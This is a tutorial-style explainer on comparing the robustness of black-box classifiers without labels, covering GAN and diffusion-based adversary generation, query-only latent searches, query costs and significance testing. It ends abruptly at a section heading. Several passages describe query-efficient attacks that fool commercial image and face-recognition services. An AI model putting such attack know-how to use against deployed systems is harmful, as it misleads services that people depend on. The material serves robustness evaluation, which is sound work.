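# Comparing the robustness of black-box classifiers without labelled data, using generated adversaries

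## What does it mean to compare robustness without labels?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It may sort emails into spam and not spam, or scans of handwritten digits into 0 to 9. Developers usually train a classifier on many examples for which people have supplied the correct category, called the ground-truth label. A classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs on which its answer matches the label.

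A highly accurate classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report on terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such a copy an adversarial example, which they define as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Robustness is a classifier's tendency to keep its answer when the input changes but the correct label does not. Comparing robustness without labels means asking which of several classifiers keeps its answers more consistently under such changes, when the tester does not have the correct labels.

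With labels, the comparison is routine. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks on image classifiers and records how many answers are still correct. The results show that accuracy and robustness are separate properties, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would pass over the robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers from that leaderboard, all trained to resist attack, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the most robust classifier was right on 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary classifier was right on 99.5% of unaltered images. When Bunzel compared classifiers with exactly the same architecture, those trained to resist attack were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending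 on the dataset and the kind of attack.

### What a tester can see

Many classifiers are available only through an interface, so a tester knows them only through the answers they return to queries. These are called black-box classifiers. With label-only access, the interface returns just the predicted class, while score access also gives a confidence for each class or for the most likely few. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on black-box image classifiers, describes a face-matching tool that reports only "match" or "mismatch" as an example of label-only access.

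A black-box model can return detailed scores without exposing its internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor, itself a language model, could submit any inputs to a medical prediction model and receive the log-odds, a confidence on a logarithmic scale. It had no access to the prediction model's weights or files. The kind of test described below needs only the predicted class, not a score.

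### The two jobs of labels

In an ordinary robustness test, the tester picks an input x that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = c(x), where f(x) is the classifier's answer and c(x) is the correct label. The tester then alters x slightly to produce x′ and queries the classifier again. A changed answer counts as a failure if the correct label is still the same, that is, if c(x′) = c(x).

Labels are used for two checks. The correctness check confirms that the original answer was right, and the meaning check confirms that the altered input still has the same label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call these conditions "initial correctness" and "truth proximity" in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a current competition on language models, uses both. As Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe the rules, a mathematics problem counts only if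 the model reliably solves it in its original wording, and the answer is "robust" if accuracy then drops by at most 0.10 under every type of rewrite. All but one of those types leave the right answer unchanged.

A label-free test compares the classifier's predictions on an input x and a variant x′, without checking whether either is correct. If f(x′) ≠ f(x), the test counts a prediction flip. The tester assumes that small changes of the chosen kind don't change the correct label, instead of checking that each variant keeps the original meaning.

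That assumption is fairly close to usual practice. Suya and colleagues point out that the attack studies they surveyed start from correctly labelled images and assume that a small alteration keeps the label. The usual labelled test therefore checks correctness but assumes that the variant keeps the original's meaning. How reasonable that is depends on how the tester makes the variants.

A generative model, or generator, turns a vector (a list of numbers) into an image or a sentence resembling its training data. For example, a generator trained on images of digits might turn a few dozen numbers into a digit, and a small change to those numbers may thicken a stroke or tilt the whole figure. The space of all possible vectors is called the latent space. Neighbouring points in it tend to produce similar digits, whereas random changes to an image's pixels mostly produce specks. The generator learns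 from unlabelled examples, so training it requires no extra labelling.

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) proposed using generated variants of inputs to compare black-box classifiers without labels. For each input, they queried the classifier repeatedly to search for a nearby point in latent space whose generated output changed the classifier's answer. They took a larger distance to that point as a sign of greater robustness.

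An adversary is a generated variant of an input that changes the classifier's answer. For a classification task, a variant preserves meaning as long as people would give it the same label as the original. In one example, the task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise had a man grilling, and the classifier correctly marked "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. When the generator changed the sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier switched to "follows". The two sentences differ in everyday meaning, but a man at a grill is presumably not walking by a dog either, so the correct label is still "contradiction" and the flip looks like a real failure. A variant can be natural without preserving the label, since an altered image of a handwritten digit can look like ordinary handwriting but show a different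 digit.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the assumption. They saw some variants drift into another class, but argued that the large distance was still informative because this happened with classifiers that had withstood smaller changes.

### Ten digits and two classifiers

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a tester counts flips. Suppose a post office wants to choose between classifiers A and B for reading handwritten digits. It has ten scans and one generated variant of each, and no labels. It sends all twenty images to both classifiers. (Using one fixed variant per scan and counting flips is simpler than searching for distances, and the logic is the same.)

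| Scan | A: original → variant | B: original → variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 2 | 1 → 7 (flip) | 1 → 1 |
| 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| 4 | 3 → 5 (flip) | 3 → 3 |
| 5 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 9 (flip) |
| 6 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| 7 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| 8 | 1 → 7 (flip) | 1 → 1 |
| 9 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 3 (flip) |
| 10 | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 |

Classifier A flips three times and B twice, so B looks more robust. Then a postal worker labels the images. Both classifiers were right throughout on scans 1, 3, 6, 7 and 10, but not on the other five.

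| Scan | Correct digit: original → variant | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 → 1 | fails on the variant | right both times |
| 4 | 3 → 5 | right both times | misses the change |
| 5 | 4 → 4 | right both times | fails on the variant |
| 8 | 7 → 7 | corrects its own error | wrong both times |
| 9 | 8 → 8 | right both times | fails on the variant |

Only one of A's three flips is a failure of robustness. On scan 8, A misclassified a 7 as a 1 but classified the variant correctly, so the flip corrected an error. On scan 4, the generator had distorted a 3 so much that it became a 5, and A was right to change its answer. Both of B's flips are failures. B therefore looks more robust when we count flips, but A is more robust when we use the labels to count failures, even though both classify nine of the ten original scans correctly.

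The literature has three definitions of an adversarial example, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) list in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* as prediction change, corrupted instance and error region. They differ in what they compare the classifier's answer on the variant with, and they give three different scores for the ten scans.

| Definition | Counts a variant when | Labels needed | A | B |
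|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | none | 3 | 2 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | originals | 2 | 3 |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | variants | 1 | 4 |

The post office cares most about the error-region count, but Wang and colleagues note that testers can rarely compute it because nobody has labelled the variants.

The digits are arranged so that the ranking reverses, and the ten scans don't show how often that happens. If misleading flips are rare, or affect both classifiers about equally, counting flips will rank the classifiers much as a labelled test would. But similar problems of each kind have been documented.

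Wang and colleagues point out that a network that always returns the same wrong answer passes a prediction-change test perfectly. Scan 8 is a mild case of this weakness. A program that returned "1" for every scan would never change its answer, so it would top the post office's ranking.

Scan 4 closely resembles an example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), in which changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. The paper also examines a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit so that people read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those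 altered by hand. The stability that the guarantee certified caused the errors, because the classifier kept its answer when the digit had changed. Language models can show the same fault. Ishraq and colleagues gave one small model competition problems with an added premise that contradicted the rest, so the right response was to report that no solution exists. In 274 attempts the model never flagged the contradiction, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem.

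In general, a tester can't avoid the problem of changed labels by choosing a measure of distance on which small changes always preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, and a tester who had a perfect classifier would not need the test.

Diochnos and colleagues worked out how far the definitions can diverge in a case simple enough for exact formulas. Inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and a classifier h answers "yes" when every position on its list holds a one. If the list has |h| positions, a tester must switch |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) positions on average to flip the answer. The first term arises because about half the listed positions start at zero and all of them must become ones. The second corrects for the rare string whose listed positions are all ones already, where one switch is enough. The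 formula doesn't depend on the correct rule, so a classifier with 20 positions on its list always scores about 10. But if the correct rule has only two positions, an input that the classifier gets wrong is on average at most three switches away. A classifier identical to the correct rule is never wrong, yet its flip-based score is still finite and possibly small.

### Who needs such a comparison

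The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance procure with purpose* warns public agencies buying AI that vendors rarely reveal a model's internal workings, and advises them to look at what the system produces in practice. Auditors are in much the same position. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only query access to the leading AI systems, and only at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive, which increases the demand for black-box methods. Extra data or computing power may sometimes make up for missing access, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this trade-off.

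A black-box classifier can still be tested with labels. For example, a hospital with query access and 500 diagnosed cases can measure accuracy in the usual way. The reason to do without labels is their cost, which matters most to people with plenty of inputs and many candidate models. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) counted over 1.9 million models available for download from a single repository and described labelling a test set for each new task as slow and expensive.

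Researchers have already greatly reduced the labelling needed to compare models, which somewhat weakens the case for doing without labels. The method of Kay and colleagues asks an expert to label only the inputs that best separate the candidates. On a suite of 26 tasks, it found a near-best model with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time. For language models, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, report label savings of up to 81.8% over the strongest rival method, and *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports savings of up to 71.67% when inputs arrive in a stream. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, estimate accuracy without any labels on the test data. Kay and colleagues are wary of choosing between models without labels, because many earlier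 label-free scores correlated poorly, or even negatively, with accuracy.

These methods all concern accuracy on unaltered inputs. A robustness test also needs labels for the variants, and if the tester searches for adversaries separately for each classifier, the labels for one classifier's variants cannot be reused for another's. With ten classifiers and 100 scans, the meaning check alone would need 1,000 new human judgements, and each additional classifier would add 100. Tramèr and colleagues paid for human labels and gave the expense as their main reason for making a single set of altered images and reusing it on every model.

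## How are adversaries generated through queries alone?

People who can see inside a neural network usually find adversaries with gradients, which measure how the network's scores respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They can then compute which change most disrupts the classification. A black-box interface returns no gradients, and some classifiers have none to return. A random forest, for instance, takes a vote among decision trees, and its answer jumps from one class to another. Zhao and colleagues therefore search the generator's latent space by trial and error.

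### The generator and the inverter

The generator is half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The other half is a critic, a network that gives each image a score. The two train against each other on unlabelled images. Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein version, which trains more stably than the original GAN and has the objective

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

Here x is a real image, z is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and E is an average. Training adjusts the critic C to score real images further above generated ones on average, and adjusts the generator G to close that gap. Training has worked when the critic's scores no longer separate real images from generated ones.

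Zhao and colleagues trained the pair on 60,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with vectors of 64 numbers. For colour photographs, they used 126,227 images of churches and the same number of towers, with vectors of 128 numbers.

A GAN runs only from vectors to images, but the tester starts with an image. The inverter, I, supplies the missing direction by mapping an image to a latent vector. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, explain, the inverter's training begins only after the generator's has finished. It minimises

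E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

The term before the plus sign is a reconstruction error. It converts a real image to a vector and back, and measures how far the result is from the original. The term after the plus sign converts a random vector to an image and back, and measures how well the inverter recovers the vector. For images, L is the straight-line distance and the weight λ is 1.

If the inverter were trained only on the reconstruction error, it could map an image to any vector that reproduces it, even one far from the region on which the generator trained. Nearby vectors might then decode to meaningless images, and distances from that vector would mean little. Training only on the latent error would limit the inverter to generated images, so it might handle real ones badly.

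Zhao and colleagues then define the adversary x* of an input x as

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector z̃ that minimises ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

The adversary is the generated input whose vector is closest to the original's, among those that the classifier f labels differently from the original. The latent distance, Δz = ‖z* − I(x)‖, measures how far apart the two vectors are.

Zhao and colleagues use a toy example to explain why they measure distance in latent space. The data points lie along a curve, and the classifier's answer changes at a horizontal line above the point x. The nearest point across the line is directly above x, where no data occur. A search in latent space instead follows the curve and crosses the line where data do occur. With real images, the changes are often easy to describe. One adversary of a handwritten 5 has a fainter vertical stroke, and LeNet,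 an early neural network for reading digits, classifies it as a 3. Adversaries that change the answer from "church" to "tower" have sharper roofs or narrower buildings. In some, a tree has become a tower, so the new answer is arguably right.

Errors in the inverter affect the measured distance. The algorithm compares each prediction with f(x), the prediction for the original image, but the generator produces every variant, and even the unperturbed vector gives only an approximate copy, G(I(x)). If the classifier's prediction already differs on this copy, the search will find a changed prediction at almost zero distance, and the tester will have measured the inverter's error. The published pseudocode does not check for this. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) searched the latent space of a face generator and tested only images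 whose copies received the same prediction as the originals. A tester comparing classifiers should apply such a filter to each one and keep only the images that pass for all of them, so that every classifier is tested on the same set.

### Expanding shells and shrinking ranges

Finding the exact minimum would mean trying every vector, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it by random sampling. Their simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, works outwards in thin shells:

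1. Query the classifier on x, compute the vector z′ = I(x), and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors with lengths between r and r + Δr, where Δr is the width of a shell, and add each to z′.
3. Decode each sum with the generator and query the classifier on the result.
4. If no answer differs from f(x), increase r by Δr and go back to step 2. Otherwise return the flipped sample closest to z′.

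The search uses most of its queries on inner shells where no sample changes class. The alternative, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. If any of the N samples in a round changes class, the distance of the closest such sample becomes the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0. If none does, the lower limit moves halfway towards the upper limit, so the next N samples cover the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than Δr, a second phase steps inwards from the closest adversary one shell at a time, and stops after a set number of consecutive shells without an adversary.

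Suppose, for example, that the nearest adversary is at distance 1.52, which the tester doesn't know, and that the search starts with an upper limit of 4, uses shells 0.1 wide, and stops after two empty shells.

| Round | Range sampled | Closest flip | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 2.40 | upper limit falls to 2.40 |
| 2 | 0 to 2.40 | 1.70 | upper limit falls to 1.70 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.70 | none | lower limit rises to 0.85 |
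| 4 | 0.85 to 1.70 | none | lower limit rises to 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.28 to 1.70 | 1.58 | upper limit falls to 1.58, lower limit returns to 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 1.58 | none | lower limit rises to 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.79 to 1.58 | none | lower limit rises to 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.19 to 1.58 | none | lower limit rises to 1.38 |
| 9 | 1.38 to 1.58 | none | range is now under 0.1, so the second phase starts |
| 10 | 1.48 to 1.58 | 1.53 | upper limit falls to 1.53 |
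| 11 | 1.43 to 1.53 | none | first empty shell |
| 12 | 1.33 to 1.43 | none | second empty shell, stop |

The search returns 1.53 after 12 rounds. Expanding shells would have needed at least 16 rounds at this width, and more than 150 at the width of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used. Thin shells slow the hybrid search much less, because cutting the width in half adds only about one round to each run of halvings. Zhao and colleagues found the hybrid search about four times faster than the simple search, with similar results, and used it to compare classifiers.

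If a round yields no adversaries, the range may still contain some. In round 3, the tester found none below 1.70, although the nearest was at 1.52. In round 5, the tester found one because the same number of samples covered a smaller range.

### Why the distance is only an upper bound

Every adversary that a search returns is an input where the classifier did change its answer, so the nearest adversary can't be farther away than the reported distance. It can be closer, because the search may not have sampled it.

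The error can be large when the latent space has many dimensions. If the boundary between two answers is flat and lies at distance w from the starting vector, a random step of length 2w crosses it only when its direction is within 60 degrees of the shortest route. In two dimensions, one random direction in three meets this condition, but in 64 dimensions only about one in 90,000 does, because nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. With 5,000 samples per shell, shells 0.01 wide and a reported distance near 1.6, the expanding search would typically report about twice the true distance to such a boundary.

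If the boundaries of two classifiers have similar shapes, random sampling will exaggerate both distances to the nearest adversary by about the same factor, without changing their order. The order can be wrong if one classifier has small, isolated pockets of adversaries close to the input and the other has a broad boundary slightly farther out. The samples will probably miss the pockets, and the less robust classifier will get the larger estimated distance.

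Zhao and colleagues say both searches are guaranteed to find an adversary, but this is true only if one exists. For the post-office program that returns "1" for every scan, the expanding search would never stop, and the hybrid search would stop without a result. The hybrid search would also find nothing if its starting limit were too small to contain a flip.

### What the queries cost

For the more accurate of the two digit classifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested, their published settings imply roughly 800,000 queries per image. They drew 5,000 samples per shell, each shell was 0.01 wide, and the average distance was about 1.6, or 160 shells. For sentences, they drew only 100 samples per shell, and average distances ranged from 0.12 to 0.26 depending on the classifier.

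The pricing page for *Amazon Rekognition*, AWS's image-recognition service, lists label detection at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month. The table applies that price to every query, including text queries. Its estimates also depend on the assumption that a search four times as fast makes a quarter of the queries.

| Input and search | Shells | Queries per input | Cost per input |
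|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, expanding shells | 160 | 800,000 | $800 |
| Digit, hybrid search | – | 200,000 | $200 |
| Sentence, Δz = 0.12, expanding shells | 12 | 1,200 | $1.20 |
| Sentence, Δz = 0.26, expanding shells | 26 | 2,600 | $2.60 |

Zhao and colleagues compared their digit classifiers on 100 test images. At this rate, the same comparison would cost $80,000 per classifier with expanding shells, or $20,000 with the hybrid search, unless the price fell with volume. They had trained the classifiers themselves, so querying them cost only the electricity, but a customer comparing commercial services would have to pay the providers for queries.

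These figures also weaken the cost argument for working without labels. On a paid interface, a tester who uses this search on images already spends $200 or more to find an adversary, and asking a person whether it still shows the same digit would add very little to that.

The text search uses fewer queries partly because it is less thorough, drawing a fiftieth as many samples per shell in a space of 100 dimensions. By the same calculation, which assumes a flat decision boundary, its reported distances would typically be more than three times too large.

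Later methods get more information from each query than random sampling, which gains almost nothing from a variant that leaves the answer unchanged. The search of Na and colleagues starts from a vector on which the classifier already gives the other answer, and repeatedly halves the line between it and the original until it reaches the boundary. There it adds small random vectors u₁, …, u_N and records +1 for each one that gets the other answer and −1 for each one that doesn't. The average of these vectors, each multiplied by its +1 or −1, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so every query contributes to the estimate whichever answer comes back. The search uses that estimate to choose its next step and repeats the process, coming closer to the original each time.

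Na and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 queries per image to make a model that recognises 307 people identify the image as a chosen person, which is harder than changing its answer to any other person. They also succeeded against a commercial celebrity-recognition service with over 10,000 identities. At $0.001 a query, the price they cited, 20,000 queries cost $20.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, or $1 to $10. The search needs only the predicted class and uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a vector and decompress it. It also removes the inverter problem described above by adding the difference G(z) − G(I(x)) to the original image x and querying the result, rather than the decoded image G(z). An unperturbed vector then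 gives back exactly the original, so reconstruction error alone can't change the predicted class.

With this solution, the queried image is no longer an output of the generator, so there is less reason to expect it to resemble the training data. Khine and colleagues argue that differences between decoded images are still meaningful. But the adversaries they aim for are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with a structural similarity above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. The correct label is therefore unlikely to change, and the test measures robustness to tiny disturbances more than to the ordinary variation in handwriting or buildings that Zhao and colleagues wanted to capture.

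### Sentences and translations

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing words at random usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a sentence autoencoder between the words and the GAN. Its encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 continuous numbers, and its decoder turns a code back into a sentence. The GAN's generator turns latent vectors of 100 numbers into codes instead of sentences, and the inverter maps codes back to latent vectors.

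To make a variant of a sentence, the tester encodes it, maps the code to a latent vector, perturbs that vector, generates a new code from it and decodes the result. The searches are otherwise the same as for images. Since many nearby vectors can decode to the same sentence, a tester who stores the classifier's answers could query each distinct sentence only once, so the number of queries might be lower than the estimate above. Latent distances for text and images belong to different spaces, so a Δz of 0.26 for a sentence can't be compared with 1.6 for a digit.

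Zhao and colleagues trained these networks on sentences of up to ten words from a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The variants are mostly fluent, but how much meaning they keep varies. "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", but also "A man is playing with an elephant". One possible explanation, from *AdvExpander* (2020), a paper on a different way to generate text adversaries, is that the dataset was too small for the inverter to learn a smooth latent space, one in which a small step changes the sentence only slightly.

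When the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a premise, the tester alters only the sentence. One published example is a real counterpart to scan 8 at the post office. In the premise, a man walks among large trees, and the sentence is "The man is lost in the woods". The correct answer is "neutral", because the premise neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. The simplest of the three classifiers first output "contradiction", then switched to "neutral" when "in the woods" became "at the woods". The search accepted the altered sentence as an adversary, although the change had corrected the classifier's answer.

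A translation system has no classes, so a change of answer has to be defined differently. Almost any change to an English sentence changes its German translation, and usually should. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the class with a probing function, a yes-or-no test that the tester writes for a property of interest. The search then looks for the nearest sentence that passes the test.

In one probe, Zhao and colleagues searched for a sentence whose German translation contains the word "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search arrived at "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google Translate rendered correctly. They point out that such results reveal no weakness, and they suggest that these examples could help a German speaker learn English.

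A more demanding probe tested for dropped verbs, accepting a sentence only if the English contained two given verbs and the German translation contained just one of them. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating". Google Translate, as of October 15, 2017, translated this as "Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen". It merged the verb "essen" ("eat") with the word for living room into an odd compound noun, so the German no longer describes anyone eating. Zhao and colleagues found several such cases and concluded that the system often dropped English words ending in "-ing".

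This probe is stricter than an ordinary flip test because it specifies what a correct translation must contain and checks the altered English sentence as well as the German output. It partly replaces a label, but covers only one kind of error. The tester writes a rule once instead of judging each sentence. The 2017 results don't show how current translation systems perform, but the technique can be used on any system whose output a simple rule can check.

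### Diffusion models in place of GANs

Research on generated adversarial images has largely moved from GANs to diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it over many small steps, often guided by a text description. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, attribute the change to diffusion's more stable training and better images, especially on large collections such as ImageNet, whose photographs cover 1,000 categories. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, add that interfering with a GAN as it generates an image often damages the image, whereas there is a mathematical justification for steering diffusion partway through.

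VENOM, a method by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, produces better pictures but needs more access to the classifier. It uses Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model. After a denoising step, VENOM computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class and nudges the image in that direction. It stops nudging once the classifier gives the wrong answer, and resumes if later steps undo the effect. VENOM changes the answer in nearly 100% of cases, but it can't be used directly to compare black-box classifiers because it needs their gradients.

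NatADiff, from Collins and colleagues, also needs gradients, but they can come from a stand-in classifier that the tester has downloaded. It steers the image towards a mixture of two classes, so that a picture meant to show one object contains features of another. The tester then sends the images to classifiers whose internals are hidden. In one experiment, the stand-in was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which misclassified 99.3% of the images made against it. Eight other classifiers misclassified between 45.3% and 72.1% of them.

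NatADiff suits a black-box comparison when used this way. A set of 2,000 images takes 2,000 queries per classifier, which costs $2 at the price above. Generating the images is slower. Each takes about 103 seconds on a single graphics card, so the set takes more than two days, but the tester can reuse it for every classifier.

The choice of stand-in can change the ranking, though. When the stand-in was ResNet-50, its larger relative ResNet-152 misclassified 72.1% of the images, while DeIT, a classifier of a different design, misclassified 67.0%. Collins and colleagues also made images against ViT-H, whose design is closer to DeIT's. The ranking reversed on those images, with ResNet-152 misclassifying 65.3% and DeIT 68.6%. This is probably because images made against one classifier transfer best to others built like it. A tester who doesn't know how the black-box classifiers work can't easily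 choose a neutral stand-in, so it would be better to use several and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Both methods also change what the tester counts. NatADiff creates its images from scratch, as VENOM does in one of its two modes, so there may be no original image from which to measure a prediction flip or latent distance. An image counts as an error if the classifier's prediction differs from the class named in the prompt. The prompt thus replaces the human label, but it isn't always reliable. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues discarded more than half of the ImageNet class names because ResNet-50 misclassified the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for them. Even with the remaining 466 names, ResNet-50's prediction matched the prompt for only 72% of unaltered pictures. The other 28% could be classifier errors or pictures of the wrong thing, and only people could tell which.

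Diffusion itself doesn't require gradients. VENOM can also start from an existing photograph, which it converts to a latent vector by running the denoising steps in reverse, much as the inverter does for a GAN. A tester could in principle perturb that vector and search through queries alone, as Zhao and colleagues did. But the search would be slow, because every candidate has to pass through the denoising steps again. Even at one second per image, the 800,000 candidates of the expanding search would take more than nine days for a single input. A diffusion-based search would therefore need one of the later methods that require only a few thousand queries.

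## How do the adversaries yield a ranking, and how certain is it?

After searching on every input, the tester has a table of latent distances with one row per input and one column per classifier. Zhao and colleagues reduce each column to two numbers. If Δzᵢⱼ is the distance on input i for classifier j, and there are n inputs, the average latent distance is

average Δz of classifier j = (Δz₁ⱼ + Δz₂ⱼ + … + Δzₙⱼ) / n

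The other number, the farthest share, is the fraction of inputs on which classifier j's adversary is farther from the original than any other classifier's. A classifier with a higher value of either number counts as more robust.

The average distance and the share can give different rankings. A few very large distances can raise the average, while a lead of 0.001 adds as much to the share as a lead of 1. The share is also easier to use when searches fail, because a tester can count a search that finds no adversary as the farthest but can't include a missing distance in an average.

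### Why every classifier gets the same inputs

Some digits are easy to turn into another digit, whichever classifier reads them. A sloppy 4 may already look like a 9, while a neat 0 may be far from everything else. If classifiers A and B were tested on different digits, A might get a lower average just because its digits were sloppier. Zhao and colleagues therefore give all the classifiers the same inputs, and the tester can compare distances input by input. These invented distances show how much that helps:

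| Digit | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.74 | 0.34 |

The standard error of a difference is roughly how much the difference would vary if the tester drew new inputs. If we treat the columns for A and B as unrelated samples, the difference of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.42 and could easily be due to chance. If we use the paired differences in the last column, the standard error is only 0.02.

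Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain with a standard formula:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other. If the two classifiers' distances have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

The benefit of pairing varies in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two language models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. The difference between their scores must be 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 with it. But Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions and finds five significant differences among the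 15 model comparisons, with or without pairing.

### Results on digits and sentences

Zhao and colleagues used 100 test images of handwritten digits, ten of each digit, and 1,260 test sentences for the entailment task. The digit classifiers were a random forest of five trees and LeNet. The simplest entailment classifier averages embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. The other two are the LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, and the TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

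| Task | Classifier | Average Δz | Farthest share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 1.24 | 0.22 | 90.45% |
| Digits | LeNet | 1.61 | 0.78 | 98.71% |
| Entailment | Word embeddings | 0.12 | 0.15 | 62.04% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 69.60% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 0.66 | 89.04% |

Both statistics rank the classifiers in the same order as test accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for the method. However, a distance that tracks accuracy may not also measure robustness. The match is also weak evidence by itself because there are so few classifiers. A random ordering would match accuracy half the time on the task with two classifiers and one time in six on the task with three, so it would match on both tasks one time in 12.

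They therefore trained more digit classifiers. One series used networks with a single hidden layer of between 2 and 1,024 neurons. Another kept the design fixed and varied the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off at random during training, from 0.9 to 0. In both series, the average distance followed roughly the same trend as accuracy. They also trained 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, amount of training data and regularisation (measures such as dropout that discourage a network from memorising its examples). They plotted accuracy against average distance for these and described the correlation as strong, but gave no coefficient.

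### Testing 78 wins out of 100

Zhao and colleagues report that the farthest shares are significant at p < 0.0005 by the sign test. They don't say which pairs of classifiers they tested, but there is only one pair for the digits, so we can check that result.

The sign test asks how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if neither classifier had an advantage. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes it for classifiers that compete on many data sets, and it works the same way with images. If the classifiers are equally good, each image is like a coin toss, and LeNet should win about 50 of 100. The probability of a result at least as extreme as 78 wins, in either direction, is

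p = 2 × [C(100, 78) + C(100, 79) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000016

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images LeNet wins. The doubling makes the test two-sided, since 78 wins for the random forest would have been equally surprising.

| Wins out of 100 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 55 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.057 |
| 61 | 0.035 |
| 65 | 0.0035 |
| 78 | 0.000000016 |

So a classifier needs 61 wins in 100 for a p-value below 0.05. The exact p-value for 60 wins is slightly above 0.05, although Demšar's approximation for larger samples, N/2 + 1.96 × √N/2, gives a threshold of 59.8.

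We can estimate the size of LeNet's advantage, which the p-value doesn't measure, from its win rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 85%, so LeNet probably wins on most digits of this kind, but the random forest wins on a substantial minority.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. This is probably reasonable for separate scans of digits, but less so for entailment sentences if several share a premise. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score.

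### Three classifiers and more

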